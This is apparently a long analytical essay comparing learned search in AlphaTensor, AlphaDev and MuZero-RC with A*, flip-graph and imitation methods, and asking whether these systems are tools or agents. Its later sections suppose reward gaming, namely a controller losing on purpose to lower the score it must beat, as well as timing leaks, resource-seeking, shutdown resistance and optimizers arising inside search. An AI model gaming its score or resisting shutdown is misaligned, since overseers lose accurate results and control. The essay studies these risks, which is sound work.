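| MuZero-RC | The team, from the encoder's statistics | The designers of VP9 | The team; the player's past results set the mark to beat | The team in tests, YouTube in use | Videos the team selected, encoded by the player | The encoder measures bits and PSNR; nothing checks how a video looks | The encoder applies each QP |

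The trained player generates its own training games. For MuZero-RC, it also generates the past results it has to beat, but the team wrote the rule that turns those results into a score.

People who had no game in mind made some of the decisions. Processor designers chose the instructions that AlphaDev can use, and VP9's designers chose the scale from 0 to 255. Matrix multiplication had no ready-made list of moves, so Fawzi and colleagues made one.

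People also review the results most closely in the games where automatic checks are strongest. A finished AlphaTensor game proves that its scheme is correct, but researchers still study the scheme before anyone uses it. There is no exact test for how good a video looks, yet nobody watches each video compressed with MuZero-RC before YouTube shows it. This is tolerable because a bad choice of QP only lowers picture quality or wastes bandwidth somewhat, and the video still plays.

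To find out how much the learned search contributed, one can keep a game, or something close to it, and replace the search.

### Sorting by random changes

Mankowitz and colleagues made this comparison themselves. In a version called AlphaDev-S, they replaced AlphaZero's method with stochastic search, which changes a program at random and tends to keep the changes that help. A change can add an instruction, swap two, or replace all or part of one. The search tries to minimize

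errors + α × length

where errors measures how many numbers end up in the wrong place and α sets how much length matters. AlphaDev-S used the same instructions, pruning rules and tests as AlphaDev, with at least as much time and computing power.

AlphaDev-S never found a working sort when it started from an empty program. When the team started it from a near-optimal program, such as a sorting network, it matched AlphaDev's lengths for sort 3, sort 4 and sort 5 and took less time. Ullrich and Hack list 0.4 seconds for AlphaDev-S on three elements, compared with six minutes for AlphaDev from scratch, and just under six hours on five elements, compared with 17.5 hours. On the variable sorts, which need branches, AlphaDev-S produced slower programs than AlphaDev even when it started from a near-optimal program.

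AlphaDev-S explored up to 31 trillion programs and AlphaDev at most 12 million. This ratio overstates AlphaDev's efficiency, because a random change and a quick test take very little computation, while AlphaDev also has to run a neural network. Time and hardware are a fairer measure. By that measure, AlphaDev clearly did better when both started from scratch, but did worse on the fixed sorts when AlphaDev-S had a head start.

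AlphaDev-S was also at a disadvantage on the variable sorts. It went through far too many programs to time them all, so it minimized length, and the team timed its correct programs only at the end. For VarSort4 and VarSort5, length is a poor guide to running time, so part of AlphaDev's lead there probably comes from optimizing a better score rather than from better exploration. Learning made that score practical to use, because the network's predictions replaced nearly all the timing measurements.

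### Sorting by A* search

Ullrich and Hack wrote a search specifically for sorting. It uses A*, a classic method that extends whichever partial solution looks best, based on the steps taken so far and an estimate of the steps remaining.

Their search tracks what a partial program does to every ordering of the input at once. For three numbers, it starts with six lists. After a compare-and-swap of the last two numbers, (1, 3, 2) and (1, 2, 3) have both become (1, 2, 3), and only three different lists remain. A finished program leaves only one, so the number of different lists roughly measures how much sorting remains. AlphaDev uses its value network to estimate this. A* took 219 seconds to find a program for three numbers without any such estimate, and 1.7 seconds when it used the number of different lists.

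The search shrinks further by dropping any program that has overwritten every copy of one of the numbers, since that number can't be recovered, and by merging programs that have the same effect. It also drops any program that leaves more than k times as many different lists as the best program one instruction shorter. For three elements, k = 2 keeps all 5,602 shortest solutions, while k = 1 is faster but keeps only 222.

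| Elements | Time, A* | Time, AlphaDev | States explored, A* | Programs explored, AlphaDev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 seconds | 6 minutes | 7,000 | 400,000 |
| 4 | 2.4 seconds | 30 minutes | 70,000 | 1 million |
| 5 | 11 minutes | 17.5 hours | 6 million | 6 million |

A* ran on what Ullrich and Hack call a standard notebook, and AlphaDev ran on Google's TPUs. A* was about 95 times as fast for five elements, and the gap was wider for three and four. But both methods explored about 6 million candidates for five elements, so AlphaDev's network had apparently become about as selective as the hand-written rules, and the remaining difference was the computation needed to train and run it.

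Ullrich and Hack give no result for six elements and say that checking every ordering becomes infeasible in practice from six onward. AlphaDev's variant for larger sorts handled up to eight elements, using a shortcut for the tests and learning from imperfect solutions.

They also tried general-purpose solvers, but none could sort four elements. Even with three, the solving time depended heavily on how people formulated the problem. The constraint solver Chuffed took 247 seconds when the goal was only that the output must be 1, 2, 3. It took 0.87 seconds after people rewrote the goal and ruled out two kinds of useless comparison. Some further hints, though valid, slowed it down again.

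### Which lengths are optimal?

Ullrich and Hack count instructions differently from the AlphaDev team, which makes their programs look much shorter. Their programs start with the numbers already in registers and leave the results there, so their counts omit the instructions that load numbers from memory and store them again. For three elements, adding three loads and three stores to their minimum of 11 instructions gives 17, the same length as AlphaDev's program.

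A two-week search of all 19-instruction programs found none that sorts four elements, so the minimum is 20. Four loads and four stores bring the total to 28, the length of both AlphaDev's program and the human benchmark. AlphaDev therefore could not have found a shorter program in this setting.

Ullrich and Hack's proof seems to cover only programs with a single spare register, because they count 10⁴⁰ possible programs for four elements, the number that four kinds of instruction and five registers allow in 20 steps. More registers, or instructions that work directly on memory, might save a step. For five elements, they put the minimum at about 33 instructions, or 43 with loads and stores, but AlphaDev has a program with 42.

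A* also found all 5,602 shortest programs for three elements, which use only 23 different combinations of instructions. Some may fail on equal numbers, because the tests didn't include any. The lower bounds still hold, since a program that fails the easier test can't pass the harder one. Ullrich and Hack timed all the programs. The fastest took 5.8 milliseconds on their test and the slowest 10.9. AlphaDev's program took 6.7 and ranked 1,494th. Inside a quick sort, it was only about 4% slower than the best one. Length predicts running time very well when programs differ in length, but a search that scores only length can't choose among programs of the same length.

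Changing the instructions made a bigger difference than searching harder. Processors also have instructions that directly return the smaller or larger of two numbers. These are the times in milliseconds:

| Elements | Best program found with conditional moves | Standard sorting network with min and max | Best program found with min and max |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.80 | 5.29 | 4.57 |
| 4 | 9.48 | 8.12 | 7.00 |
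| 5 | 14.84 | 12.23 | 10.66 |

A standard sorting network with these instructions beats the best program Ullrich and Hack found with AlphaDev's kind of instructions. No search can find that network if people leave the instructions it needs out of the allowed moves.

### Neri's shorter programs

Mankowitz and colleagues wrote that no program shorter than 17 instructions exists for sort 3. *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) gives two counterexamples, one with 14 instructions and one with 15.

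The 14-instruction program contains a loop. It sorts the first two numbers, compares the larger one with the third, and stops if they are in order. Otherwise it swaps them and repeats. The program breaks AlphaDev's rules by jumping backwards, comparing a register with a memory location, and reading the third number more than once. It also executes more instructions than it contains, because some run twice.

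The 15-instruction program has no branches. It makes all three comparisons first and combines the results into a single number, using instructions that include a flag when they add or subtract. It then uses a small table to find each input's position in the sorted list and writes the input there. For the list 9, 4, 7, the comparisons show that 4 is less than 9, 7 is not less than 4, and 7 is less than 9, so the table puts 9 last, 4 first and 7 in the middle.

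Mankowitz and colleagues proved their claim for their own game, where programs consist only of moves, comparisons and conditional moves, but stated it as a fact about processors. Neri's examples refute that broader statement but not the narrower claim, which Ullrich and Hack confirmed independently and presume is what the team meant.

Neri also wrote a plain C++ version that compiles to 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's program. It was still 7 to 29% faster on two computers, depending on the compiler and processor. Neri thinks someone had very likely written it before. In Ullrich and Hack's tests, AlphaDev's program was faster than Neri's best one on isolated lists of three, but slower inside both quick sort and merge sort.

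### Matrix multiplication by flips

Within months of AlphaTensor's publication, *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication* (Kauers and Moosbauer, 2022) presented a search that uses no neural network. It starts with a complete, correct scheme, such as the schoolbook method, and rewrites it a little at a time.

The basic step is a flip, which applies to two terms that share a factor. In the schoolbook method, a11·b11 goes into c11, and a11·b12 goes into c12. Both contain a11, so a flip can replace them with

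- a11·b11, which goes into both c11 and c12
- a11·(b12 − b11), which goes into c12

The entry c12 now receives a11·b11 + a11·b12 − a11·b11, which still equals a11·b12. The number of multiplications stays the same, but the new terms may share factors with other terms, which would allow new flips.

Sometimes two terms come to share two factors. If a·b and a·b′ both go into c, then a·(b + b′) can replace them. This replacement, called a reduction, saves one multiplication. Kauers and Moosbauer flip at random until a reduction becomes possible. Reductions are much rarer than flips, but common enough for the search to reach good schemes in a reasonable time.

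A random walk can get stuck, so *Adaptive Flip Graph Algorithm for Matrix Multiplication* (Arai, Ichikawa and Hukushima, 2023) added a plus step, which splits a term in two. This temporarily makes the scheme longer but gives it more shared factors, so the walk can continue.

Flip search uses a different game from AlphaTensor's. In TensorGame, the state is the part of the tensor that remains, and a player who runs out of moves has no algorithm. Every state in a flip graph is already a correct algorithm, so there are no failed games to learn from and no need to judge how close an unfinished game is to the end. The success of flip search shows that finding algorithms for small matrices doesn't require a neural network, but it doesn't isolate the effect of learning, because Kauers and Moosbauer also changed the states and moves.

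Medley and colleagues play this game modulo 2, where each factor for matrices up to 8 × 8 fits into a single 64-bit word. Their program makes over a billion steps a second on one graphics processor for sizes up to 7 × 7. In all ten runs, it matched AlphaTensor's count of 47 multiplications for 4 × 4 matrices. AlphaTensor needed about a week on far more hardware, but it was learning every size up to 5 × 5 in that time.

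They also proved that, modulo 2, flips and pluses connect every scheme to every other, so a walk from the schoolbook method can in principle reach the shortest scheme. The proof gives no upper limit on how long that may take. In five-minute runs on 5 × 5 matrices, their program reduced the number of multiplications from 125 to about 108 on average, while AlphaTensor had reached 96.

Moosbauer and Poole (2025) set the current 5 × 5 record of 93 multiplications in *Flip Graphs with Symmetry and New Matrix Multiplication Schemes*. They search only schemes that stay the same under a chosen symmetry, such as rotating the roles of the three matrices. The terms of these schemes come in groups, and each search step changes a whole group. This leaves far fewer schemes to search but excludes all the asymmetric ones.

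| Product | Arithmetic | AlphaTensor | Lowest count now known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 by 4 × 4 | Modulo 2 | 47 | 47 |
| 4 × 4 by 4 × 4 | Ordinary numbers | 49 | 48 |
| 4 × 5 by 5 × 5 | Ordinary numbers | 76 | 76 |
| 5 × 5 by 5 × 5 | Modulo 2 | 96 | 93 |
| 5 × 5 by 5 × 5 | Ordinary numbers | 98 | 93 |

Nobody seems to have beaten AlphaTensor's 76. The 48 came from AlphaEvolve, a later DeepMind system that uses language models, not from flips. AlphaEvolve's scheme uses complex numbers. *Exploring Commutative Matrix Multiplication Schemes via Flip Graphs* (Wood, 2025) cites a later version by Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic that works without complex numbers. Their version uses the fraction ½, which was not on AlphaTensor's list of allowed entries.

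Flip search has also made progress on larger products with modest hardware. *Fast Matrix Multiplication in Small Formats* (Perminov, 2026) improved the best known multiplication counts for 79 sizes. A 20-core workstation usually ran for a week at a time and found one to five improvements a day. The software can also move between sizes, for example by adding a column to a matrix and continuing the search from there. *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication* (Kauers and Wood, 2025) introduced this idea. AlphaTensor similarly found its 47-multiplication algorithm only when it trained on several sizes.

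Perminov often searches for a scheme modulo 2 and then tries to convert it to ordinary numbers. The software corrects the scheme so that it holds modulo 4, then 8, then 16, and after each step looks for whole numbers or fractions that fit. This doesn't always succeed, but it allows many more possible answers than the AlphaTensor team's method, which only tried putting a plus or minus sign on each 1.

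People still make choices in flip search. Medley and colleagues have to set how long their program looks for a flip before it tries a plus. At the lowest setting, every run missed its target on all four sizes tested, and the best setting varied by size.

### Video compression by imitation

*Neural Rate Control for Video Encoding using Imitation Learning* (Mao, Gu and colleagues, 2020) had already described a VP9 controller whose game had much the same states, moves and limit as MuZero-RC's. The two controllers differed mainly in how they learned.

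The team first looked for good QPs for each training video separately. They used an evolution strategy, which makes random changes to a whole list of QPs, encodes the video with each version, and shifts the list toward the changes that scored well. The score was

PSNR − 0.02 × overshoot

with the overshoot in kilobits per second and no penalty for staying below the target. A fixed price worked here, although it failed badly for the Lagrangian MuZero player. One likely reason is that 0.02 dB is about four times what Mandhane and colleagues give as the average gain from one extra kilobit per second, so overshooting rarely pays. Another is that unused bits earn nothing, so the search has no reason to stay far below the target.

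This search reduced bitrate by 13% on average at equal PSNR without a neural network, but it has to encode the same video repeatedly. At more than 300 milliseconds per frame, a 150-frame clip takes at least 45 seconds, so 100 attempts would take over an hour. The network that Mao and colleagues trained to imitate the results takes 15 milliseconds per frame and needs only one encoding.

Imitation alone saved almost 10% but met the bitrate target on only about 20% of test videos. Many lists of QPs are about equally good, and the network had learned from a mixture of strategies. The team therefore let the network encode videos itself, relabelled each result with the bitrate it reached as the target, and trained it on these more consistent examples. They also added a hand-written correction that raises or lowers the QP when the number of bits used leaves its usual range.

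The final controller saved a median of 8.5%, which looks better than MuZero-RC's 6.28%. The evaluations differ too much to support that conclusion:

| | Imitation controller | MuZero-RC |
|---|---|---|
| Test clips | 200, without very easy or very hard ones | 3,062 |
| Target bitrates | 512 kbps only | Nine, from 256 to 768 kbps |
| Saving at equal PSNR | 8.5%, median | 4.72%, or 6.28% for the augmented version, average |
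| How the saving was measured | One encoding against libvpx's curve | Between two whole curves |
| Close to target | 64%, against 70.5% for libvpx | 84%, or 70% for the augmented version, against 71% for libvpx |

"Close" means 480 to 520 kbps for the imitation controller and within 5% of the target for MuZero-RC. By these measures, the imitation controller was slightly less accurate than libvpx, and the standard MuZero-RC was clearly more accurate than libvpx. This suggests that MuZero-RC, the later method, was better at keeping to the limit, but it doesn't show which method saves more bits.

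Learning is hardest to replace in video compression, because each upload needs its own QPs and a separate search for every video would be too slow. Training may not have needed MuZero's tree search, since Mao and colleagues got useful results without it.

### The case for learned search

AlphaTensor and AlphaDev reached several of these results first. Nobody had published a 47-multiplication scheme for 4 × 4 matrices before AlphaTensor, or the swap move before AlphaDev. Later researchers knew that better solutions existed and roughly how short they were. Ullrich and Hack's search, for example, can take a maximum length and discard anything longer. Still, coming first is weak evidence that learning was necessary. Random flips need so little computing that someone could have found the same matrix schemes earlier if anyone had thought of the method.

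Learned search also needs less design for each problem. Counting the different lists that remain is useful only for sorting, and flips don't help with video, whereas all three DeepMind systems share most of one algorithm. But the difference is one of degree, since AlphaTensor depended on synthetic games and AlphaDev on pruning rules, and flips also work beyond ordinary matrix products. *Faster Algorithms for Structured Matrix Multiplication via Flip Graph Search* (Khoruzhii, Gelß and Pokutta, 2025) applied flips to matrices with a special structure, and Perminov credits the paper with improvements in 13 of 15 such cases.

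The case for learned search is most convincing when the score is slow to measure or no formula describes it. Flip search counts terms and A* counts instructions, which takes almost no time. Timing a program or encoding a video takes far longer, and a trained network can predict the results well enough to guide the search or the controller. AlphaDev's results on branching programs and MuZero-RC's on video are therefore better evidence for learned search than the more famous results on 4 × 4 matrices and three-element sorts.

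### Carrying a game to a new problem

People still had much work to do for a later version of AlphaTensor, even though the algorithm stayed almost the same. *Quantum Circuit Optimization with AlphaTensor* (Ruiz, Laakkonen and colleagues, 2024) introduced AlphaTensor-Quantum, which searches for quantum circuits that use as few T gates as possible. T gates are the most resource-intensive operations in an error-corrected quantum computer.

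The team could still have the player clear a tensor by subtracting simple terms, with a one-point penalty for each. They needed a way to turn a circuit into a tensor, and they used a symmetric tensor with arithmetic modulo 2. A move is therefore one list of zeros and ones, used three times, whereas AlphaTensor chooses three lists. Each move corresponds to one T gate. The team also redesigned the network because the tensors can be much larger than AlphaTensor's.

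Designing the score took the most knowledge of the subject. Engineers know constructions, called gadgets, that carry out certain groups of operations with fewer resources. For example, seven moves that fit together in the right way form a Toffoli gate, which a gadget can implement with about the same resources as two T gates. The team added a rule that recognizes such groups and gives points back, so that the seven moves lose only two points in total. Without this rule, the score would not have favored circuits that suit the gadgets. The score still counts only T gates and their equivalents, so a circuit can gain any number of gates that need fewer resources without losing a point.

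## Are these three systems tools or agents?

AlphaTensor can look like an agent or a tool, depending on which part of it one has in mind. In NeurIPS's *AlphaTensor*, the abstract of a conference talk, the speaker calls the system an agent and its algorithms provably correct. "Agent" describes the player, and "provably correct" describes the formulas it finds. At least four things go by the name of each system:

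- the training process, which plays games and adjusts the network
- the trained network, a fixed set of numbers that turns a state into probabilities for moves and an estimated return
- the search at the time of use, which simulates continuations before each move
- the output, which is a formula, a program or a stream of QPs

AlphaTensor and AlphaDev find their results in the games they play during training. Afterward, people need only those results and can shut the systems down. MuZero-RC's network is mainly useful after training, and in the published evaluation it runs without search.

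Researchers have proposed several tests for telling agents from other systems. Their results conflict, and a single test can give different results for different parts of the same system.

### Who carries out the choice?

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew a well-known distinction between tools and agents in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a critique of a charity concerned with risks from advanced AI. He describes both as programs that first calculate which action would maximize some quantity, given a fixed set of data. A tool then shows the user that action, its likely effects and some alternatives, while an agent carries the action out.

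Karnofsky's main example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the user to follow, change or ignore. The chess program Rybka also counts as a tool. IBM's Watson had an "agent mode" for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could also list its candidate answers with their scores. Whenever programmers can separate a program's calculations from the actions based on them, they can make it display the results instead of acting on them.

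By this test, AlphaTensor and AlphaDev are tools. They execute every move they choose, but the moves change only a tensor or a draft program, and people decide what to do with the result. MuZero-RC is an agent, because the encoder applies each QP without human review.

That verdict depends on what counts as one action. YouTube compresses a video before anyone watches it, so it could in principle treat the finished file as a proposal that it can inspect and reject. MuZero-RC would then act on its own while compressing each video, but YouTube would be using it as a tool to produce compressed videos.

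Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, replied that such a tool sounds simple in English but would be hard to specify as a program. It would need a way to understand what the user wants, a model of the world, a planning method and a way to explain its plans. Each of these can go wrong in a tool as easily as in an agent.

AlphaTensor avoids most of these difficulties. People wrote the goal down as a score, exact subtraction replaces a world model, and a proof of correctness makes an explanation unnecessary. The program only has to plan. MuZero-RC faces more of them because its score is a proxy, its model of the encoder is learned, and it doesn't explain why it chooses one QP over another.

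### Selection and control

*Selection vs Control*, a 2019 essay by Abram Demski, divides optimization into two types. A selection process can try many options, get feedback on each and output the best, so only the final choice matters. A control process, such as the targeting system of a heat-seeking missile, follows a single path through the world. It can't undo a choice, and each choice affects which options remain.

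AlphaTensor as a whole is a selection process, because it plays an enormous number of games and one short game is enough for success, however many others fail. MuZero-RC is a control process when it compresses a new video, because it goes through the frames once and can't recover the bits it has used. Its training was closer to selection, because it encoded each clip many times and none of those encodings had to be kept.

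Demski notes that people often use a search to design a controller. Reinforcement learning began as a way for programs to learn while they act, but developers now often use it to produce a program that will act later. MuZero-RC fits this description well.

Each type can also contain the other. AlphaTensor is a controller within one game because it can't undo a move, but before each move it compares hundreds of simulated continuations, which is selection. Demski describes chess programs the same way and considers a controller with a search inside it clearly agent-like. But Demski thinks systems become agent-like somewhere before that stage, on a scale that runs from bottle caps through thermostats to plants. A matrix formula belongs with the bottle caps because it doesn't sense or adjust anything. MuZero-RC's network resembles an elaborate thermostat because it receives the number of bits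 used so far and changes the QP accordingly.

### Judging a system by its behavior

A different approach ignores what is inside the system. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, ask which of two descriptions better explains what a system does. A device description gives a rule for turning inputs into outputs. An agent description gives a goal and assumes that the system mostly acts to achieve it. If both kinds of description start out equally likely, then

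P(agent | behavior) = G / (G + D)

where G is the probability that the agent descriptions give to the observed behavior and D is the probability that the device descriptions give to it.

They tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four colored balloons. Each agent description names one balloon as the goal. Each device description is a table that gives the next step for each combination of the previous step and whatever is directly ahead. With 24 possible situations and four directions, there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, such tables.

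When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent descriptions were about 940 times as likely as the device descriptions. When it ran in circles, the device descriptions were much more likely. A route to the blue balloon that took 66 steps, when 36 would have been enough, still counted as agent behavior because the balloon was hard to reach.

Orseau and colleagues think that the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, lends itself strongly to a description in terms of goals, even without tree search. A mechanical description would be mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot.

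By the same reasoning, MuZero-RC's network looks like an agent. We can predict its QPs well by assuming that it aims for the highest PSNR within the target bitrate. This assumption also lets us predict the trouble with slideshows, which we couldn't do by assuming that it aims to please viewers.

A matrix formula is easier to describe as a device than as an agent, because it carries out the same list of operations on any numbers. A sorting program is harder to classify, because "put the numbers in order" is shorter than a list of 17 instructions and predicts every output. Orseau and colleagues place thermostats on the borderline between device and agent for a similar reason, but few people would call a 17-instruction sorting routine an agent.

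### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that a test based only on behavior can give the wrong answer by coincidence. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. They define agents roughly as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently.

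Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it intended only 75% of the time and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 90%. If the mouse aims right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it aims left, its chance is 0.30. Now suppose the ice gets worse and the mouse slips 75% of the time. The two chances trade places, so a mouse that knows about the change will aim left. This change of policy is what makes the mouse an agent.

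A thermostat fails the test because it would keep switching the heater on in the cold even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. Its designers, however, would have built a different thermostat if they had known the heater would cool the room. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. Likewise, in reinforcement learning they count the training process as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces.

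If engineers reversed MuZero-RC's QP scale so that 0 meant the strongest compression, a new training run would produce a controller suited to the reversed scale. The existing network would still tend to raise the QP after using too many bits, and raising it would now use even more.

Search makes the answer less clear-cut. AlphaTensor's search uses the real rules of the game, so if someone changed what a move does, the simulations would immediately include the change and might lead to a different move without retraining. The adaptation would be only partial, because the network would still propose moves and estimate returns as if the old rules applied. MuZero's search uses a learned model of the rules, and if that model were frozen, its plans would not adapt even this much. By this test, a system that searches with the true rules is more of an agent than one that searches with learned rules.

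The result also depends on how finely one divides the system. Kenton and colleagues consider a common design in which a "critic" predicts rewards and an "actor" uses those predictions to choose actions. The system appears to try only to make accurate predictions if one models just the critic as an agent, but it clearly tries to influence the world if one models it as a whole. AlphaTensor's value network likewise learns only to predict returns, but together with the search it produces short games.

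### A player outside its game

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two imaginary characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the entire game in his mind, and he never has to think about himself because he isn't in the game. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change. She has no clear boundary between herself and the world, is too small to model all of it, and can alter herself because she is made of the same material as everything else.

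The three DeepMind systems are much closer to Alexei. None of their states includes the player's own program or the computers that run it. But unlike Alexei, AlphaTensor can't hold its whole game in memory.

AlphaTensor's speed experiment comes closest to Emmy's situation. AlphaTensor searched for faster ways to multiply matrices, a calculation its own neural network relies on. It also tuned some schemes for a TPU, the type of chip it trained on. Such a scheme could speed up a later version of AlphaTensor, but only if people installed it.

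Demski and Garrabrant also warn that a search through a rich enough set of possibilities may find something that is itself an optimizer, with aims of its own. A list of 47 multiplications or a short sorting program is too small to contain one. Training searches a much richer set, the possible network weights, so this concern applies more to the systems that play the games than to their outputs.

### How the verdicts differ

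| Part | Carries out its own choices? | Selection or control? | Easier to describe by a goal? | Adapts if its actions have different effects? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training process | Only in the game | Selection | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaTensor or AlphaDev playing one game with search | Only in the game | Control, with selection inside | Yes | Partly |
| MuZero-RC's network in use | Yes, for each frame | Control | Yes | No |
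| Matrix formula | No | Neither | No | No |
| Sorting program | No | Neither | Unclear | No |

MuZero-RC acts on every video frame without searching, while AlphaTensor searches extensively and produces a formula that people apply. Looking ahead and acting on the world are therefore separate properties, although people often combine them when they talk about agents. MuZero-RC is the more relevant example for concerns about actions that nobody approved, and AlphaTensor for concerns about strategies that nobody expected.

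*The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) treats agency as a spectrum rather than a yes-or-no property. It traces this idea to Wooldridge and Jennings, who in 1995 distinguished a weak notion of agency from a stronger one. The weak notion requires autonomy, communication with other agents, timely responses to the environment, and initiative in pursuing goals. The stronger notion adds human-like properties such as beliefs, intentions and obligations.

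MuZero-RC's network works without human supervision, responds to each frame and saves bits for later frames, but it doesn't communicate with other agents. It would fall somewhere in the middle of a scale from tool to agent. AlphaTensor might too, but for quite different reasons. A single score wouldn't show that difference, so a list of properties seems more useful.

### The argument from a bounded game

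Someone who regards all three systems as tools can accept most of these verdicts and still argue that the label "agent" is misleading, because the usual reasons for worrying about agents don't apply. Kenton and colleagues mention two of those reasons, namely that agents may try to acquire resources and to preserve themselves, since both help with a wide range of goals. The argument goes as follows:

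1. Only effects inside the game change the score.
2. No move reaches anything outside the game.
3. Seeking resources or resisting shutdown therefore earns nothing, so training doesn't teach it.

AlphaTensor's basic game fits the argument very well. The score depends only on the moves, which are subtractions, and on what is left of the tensor. Each extra move loses the player a point, so the player does best by clearing the tensor and ending the game as soon as possible.

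When a score depends on running time, effects outside the game, such as changes in a chip's clock speed, can change it. AlphaTensor's speed bonus is based on the running time of Strassen's method divided by that of the new scheme. If a scheme left the chip hot enough to slow the next run of Strassen's method by 2%, the ratio would rise by about 0.02 and the bonus by 0.1 points, although the scheme was no faster.

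There is no sign that this happened, and the player could have done little to cause it, since it controlled only the arrangement of a few dozen multiplications and the additions around them. AlphaDev's programs also ran on real machines, but their instructions could reach only registers and the memory set aside for the task, so they could not tamper with the timing service. In both cases the score depended on the outside world, but the limits on moves kept the system contained.

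**Scores from earlier games.** MuZero-RC has a subtler leak, because it competes with its own past results. A bad encoding lowers the average that the next one has to beat. Say the average for a clip is 38.2 dB, and the player deliberately produces an encoding at 30 dB. It loses that game, and the new average is

0.1 × 38.2 + 0.9 × 30 = 30.82 dB

The player could then beat the average by 0.1 dB each time, as long as every encoding stayed within the target bitrate. Each win would raise the average by 0.09 dB, so one deliberate loss would allow about 80 wins before the average was back at 38.2 dB.

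Training doesn't teach this trick, because it credits each choice of QP only with the result of its own game. The inputs that Mandhane and colleagues list also leave out the past averages, so the player doesn't directly receive the score it has to beat. If developers rewarded the total over many encodings instead, the same scoring rule would favor losing on purpose. What counts as one game therefore depends on how training assigns credit as well as on the rules.

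On YouTube, MuZero's choices have effects outside the game, since each QP affects a video that people watch. A frozen network can't learn from how they respond. But freezing the network may not be enough if people's responses shaped the score, as another example from Kenton and colleagues shows.

It concerns systems that recommend content, which might push users toward more extreme views because their clicks then become easier to predict. Tom Everitt, one of Kenton's co-authors, had earlier helped propose scoring recommendations by the clicks a model of the user predicts, so that the system would have no incentive to change anyone's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually build such a model from the clicks of past users. If people reacted to recommendations differently, the model would be different, and so would the policy trained on it. The policy therefore still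 adapts to its influence on people, even though no real user takes part in its game.

MuZero-RC's published score has no such connection, because PSNR compares only pixels. A controller trained to maximize predicted viewing time would have one.

A trained network may behave unexpectedly in a new setting, even in ways that training never rewarded. Mandhane and colleagues trained MuZero-RC only on short, low-resolution clips with a narrow range of target bitrates. A ten-minute high-definition video would differ in all three respects, and nobody has published how the same network would handle one.

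If the video compression network fails, it will probably waste bits or blur frames. It can only choose a quantization parameter (QP) from a short list, and no QP can give it more computing power or prevent an operator from stopping the encoder. In unfamiliar conditions, that list is a better safeguard than the score, because it still limits the network when the network behaves badly.

The argument from a bounded game holds up fairly well for these three systems, but it doesn't establish that they are tools. By the test of Kenton and colleagues, AlphaTensor's training process is an agent no matter how limited its game is. MuZero-RC also learns to guard a resource when it saves bits for later frames, though bits are the only resource in its game. The same kind of training might teach a player to guard money or computing time if the game included them, so the protection comes from how people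 formulate the game rather than from the algorithm itself.

### Harmful answers that people carry out

Sealing a game doesn't protect people from a harmful answer they choose to use. Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, both argue that a powerful search can be dangerous even if it only makes suggestions. A search returns whatever scores best, and any written goal leaves out much of what people care about. The more possibilities a search covers, the more likely the best-scoring one does well at the expense of something the goal omits.

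*Tools versus agents* gives the crude example of an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and lists killing everyone and curing all diseases as possible plans. Anyone who read the list would reject the killing. Bad plans are harder to reject when people can't see their faults, as in Yudkowsky's example of a DNA sequence that supposedly produces a protein to cure cancer. A doctor can't tell from the sequence how the protein will fold, let alone what else it might do in the body.

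Asking for an explanation may not help. A chess program's full reason for a move is a tree of billions of positions, which no one can read. Developers could add a reward for explanations that people find convincing, but the search would then favor convincing explanations whether or not they were true. People's approval is supposed to be an independent check, and it would no longer be independent if the search optimized for it.

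Another objection is that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think. Yudkowsky argues this in a passage that *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces. Bostrom adds that a sophisticated search might plan its own work and look for more computing power for it. Karnofsky found Yudkowsky's passage vague and replied that it didn't address the comparison with ordinary software, which can optimize and still run as a tool.

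The three DeepMind systems support Karnofsky's view on this point, at least at their level of ability. Tree search does direct its own computation, since it selects which continuation to examine next. But people set the number of simulations, and no move the system makes can increase it.

Most of the worry about harmful answers also doesn't apply to a matrix formula. For 4 × 4 matrices, the tensor has 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 cells. To check a scheme with 49 multiplications, a computer adds up 49 products for each cell, about 200,000 in total, and compares the sums with the tensor. This takes far less computation than a week of training, and it covers every possible input. Any two correct formulas give the same product in exact arithmetic, so a formula that passes can't contain a hidden harmful result. Speed, memory use and rounding errors can still differ, and people have to examine those separately.

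The check is less complete for the other outputs:

| Output | What the check covers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix formula | Every input, in exact arithmetic | Speed and rounding errors |
| Sorting program | Every ordering of the input | The cost of comparisons in other people's programs |
| VarInt decoder | 80 chosen inputs | Errors on any other input |
| Stream of QPs | Bitrate and PSNR | How the video looks to viewers |

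MuZero-RC's handling of slideshows, which scored well but served viewers badly, is a small, real example of what Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe. The harm was minor because a QP can do so little. A new drug, an economic policy or a large program can do far more, and the objection applies in full to these because no set of tests comes close to covering everything people want from them.

Human review can still catch some of what a score leaves out, as the LLVM reviewers did with slow comparisons. But those reviewers were experts, and they took more than two months to review three short functions.

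Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists other ways a system that only answers questions could cause trouble. The system's answers might steer users toward easy and useless questions, or lead to changes that make the world simpler to predict. People could also misuse a system that is safe in itself, and an exact check on each answer does not prevent that.

### Economic pressure to remove people

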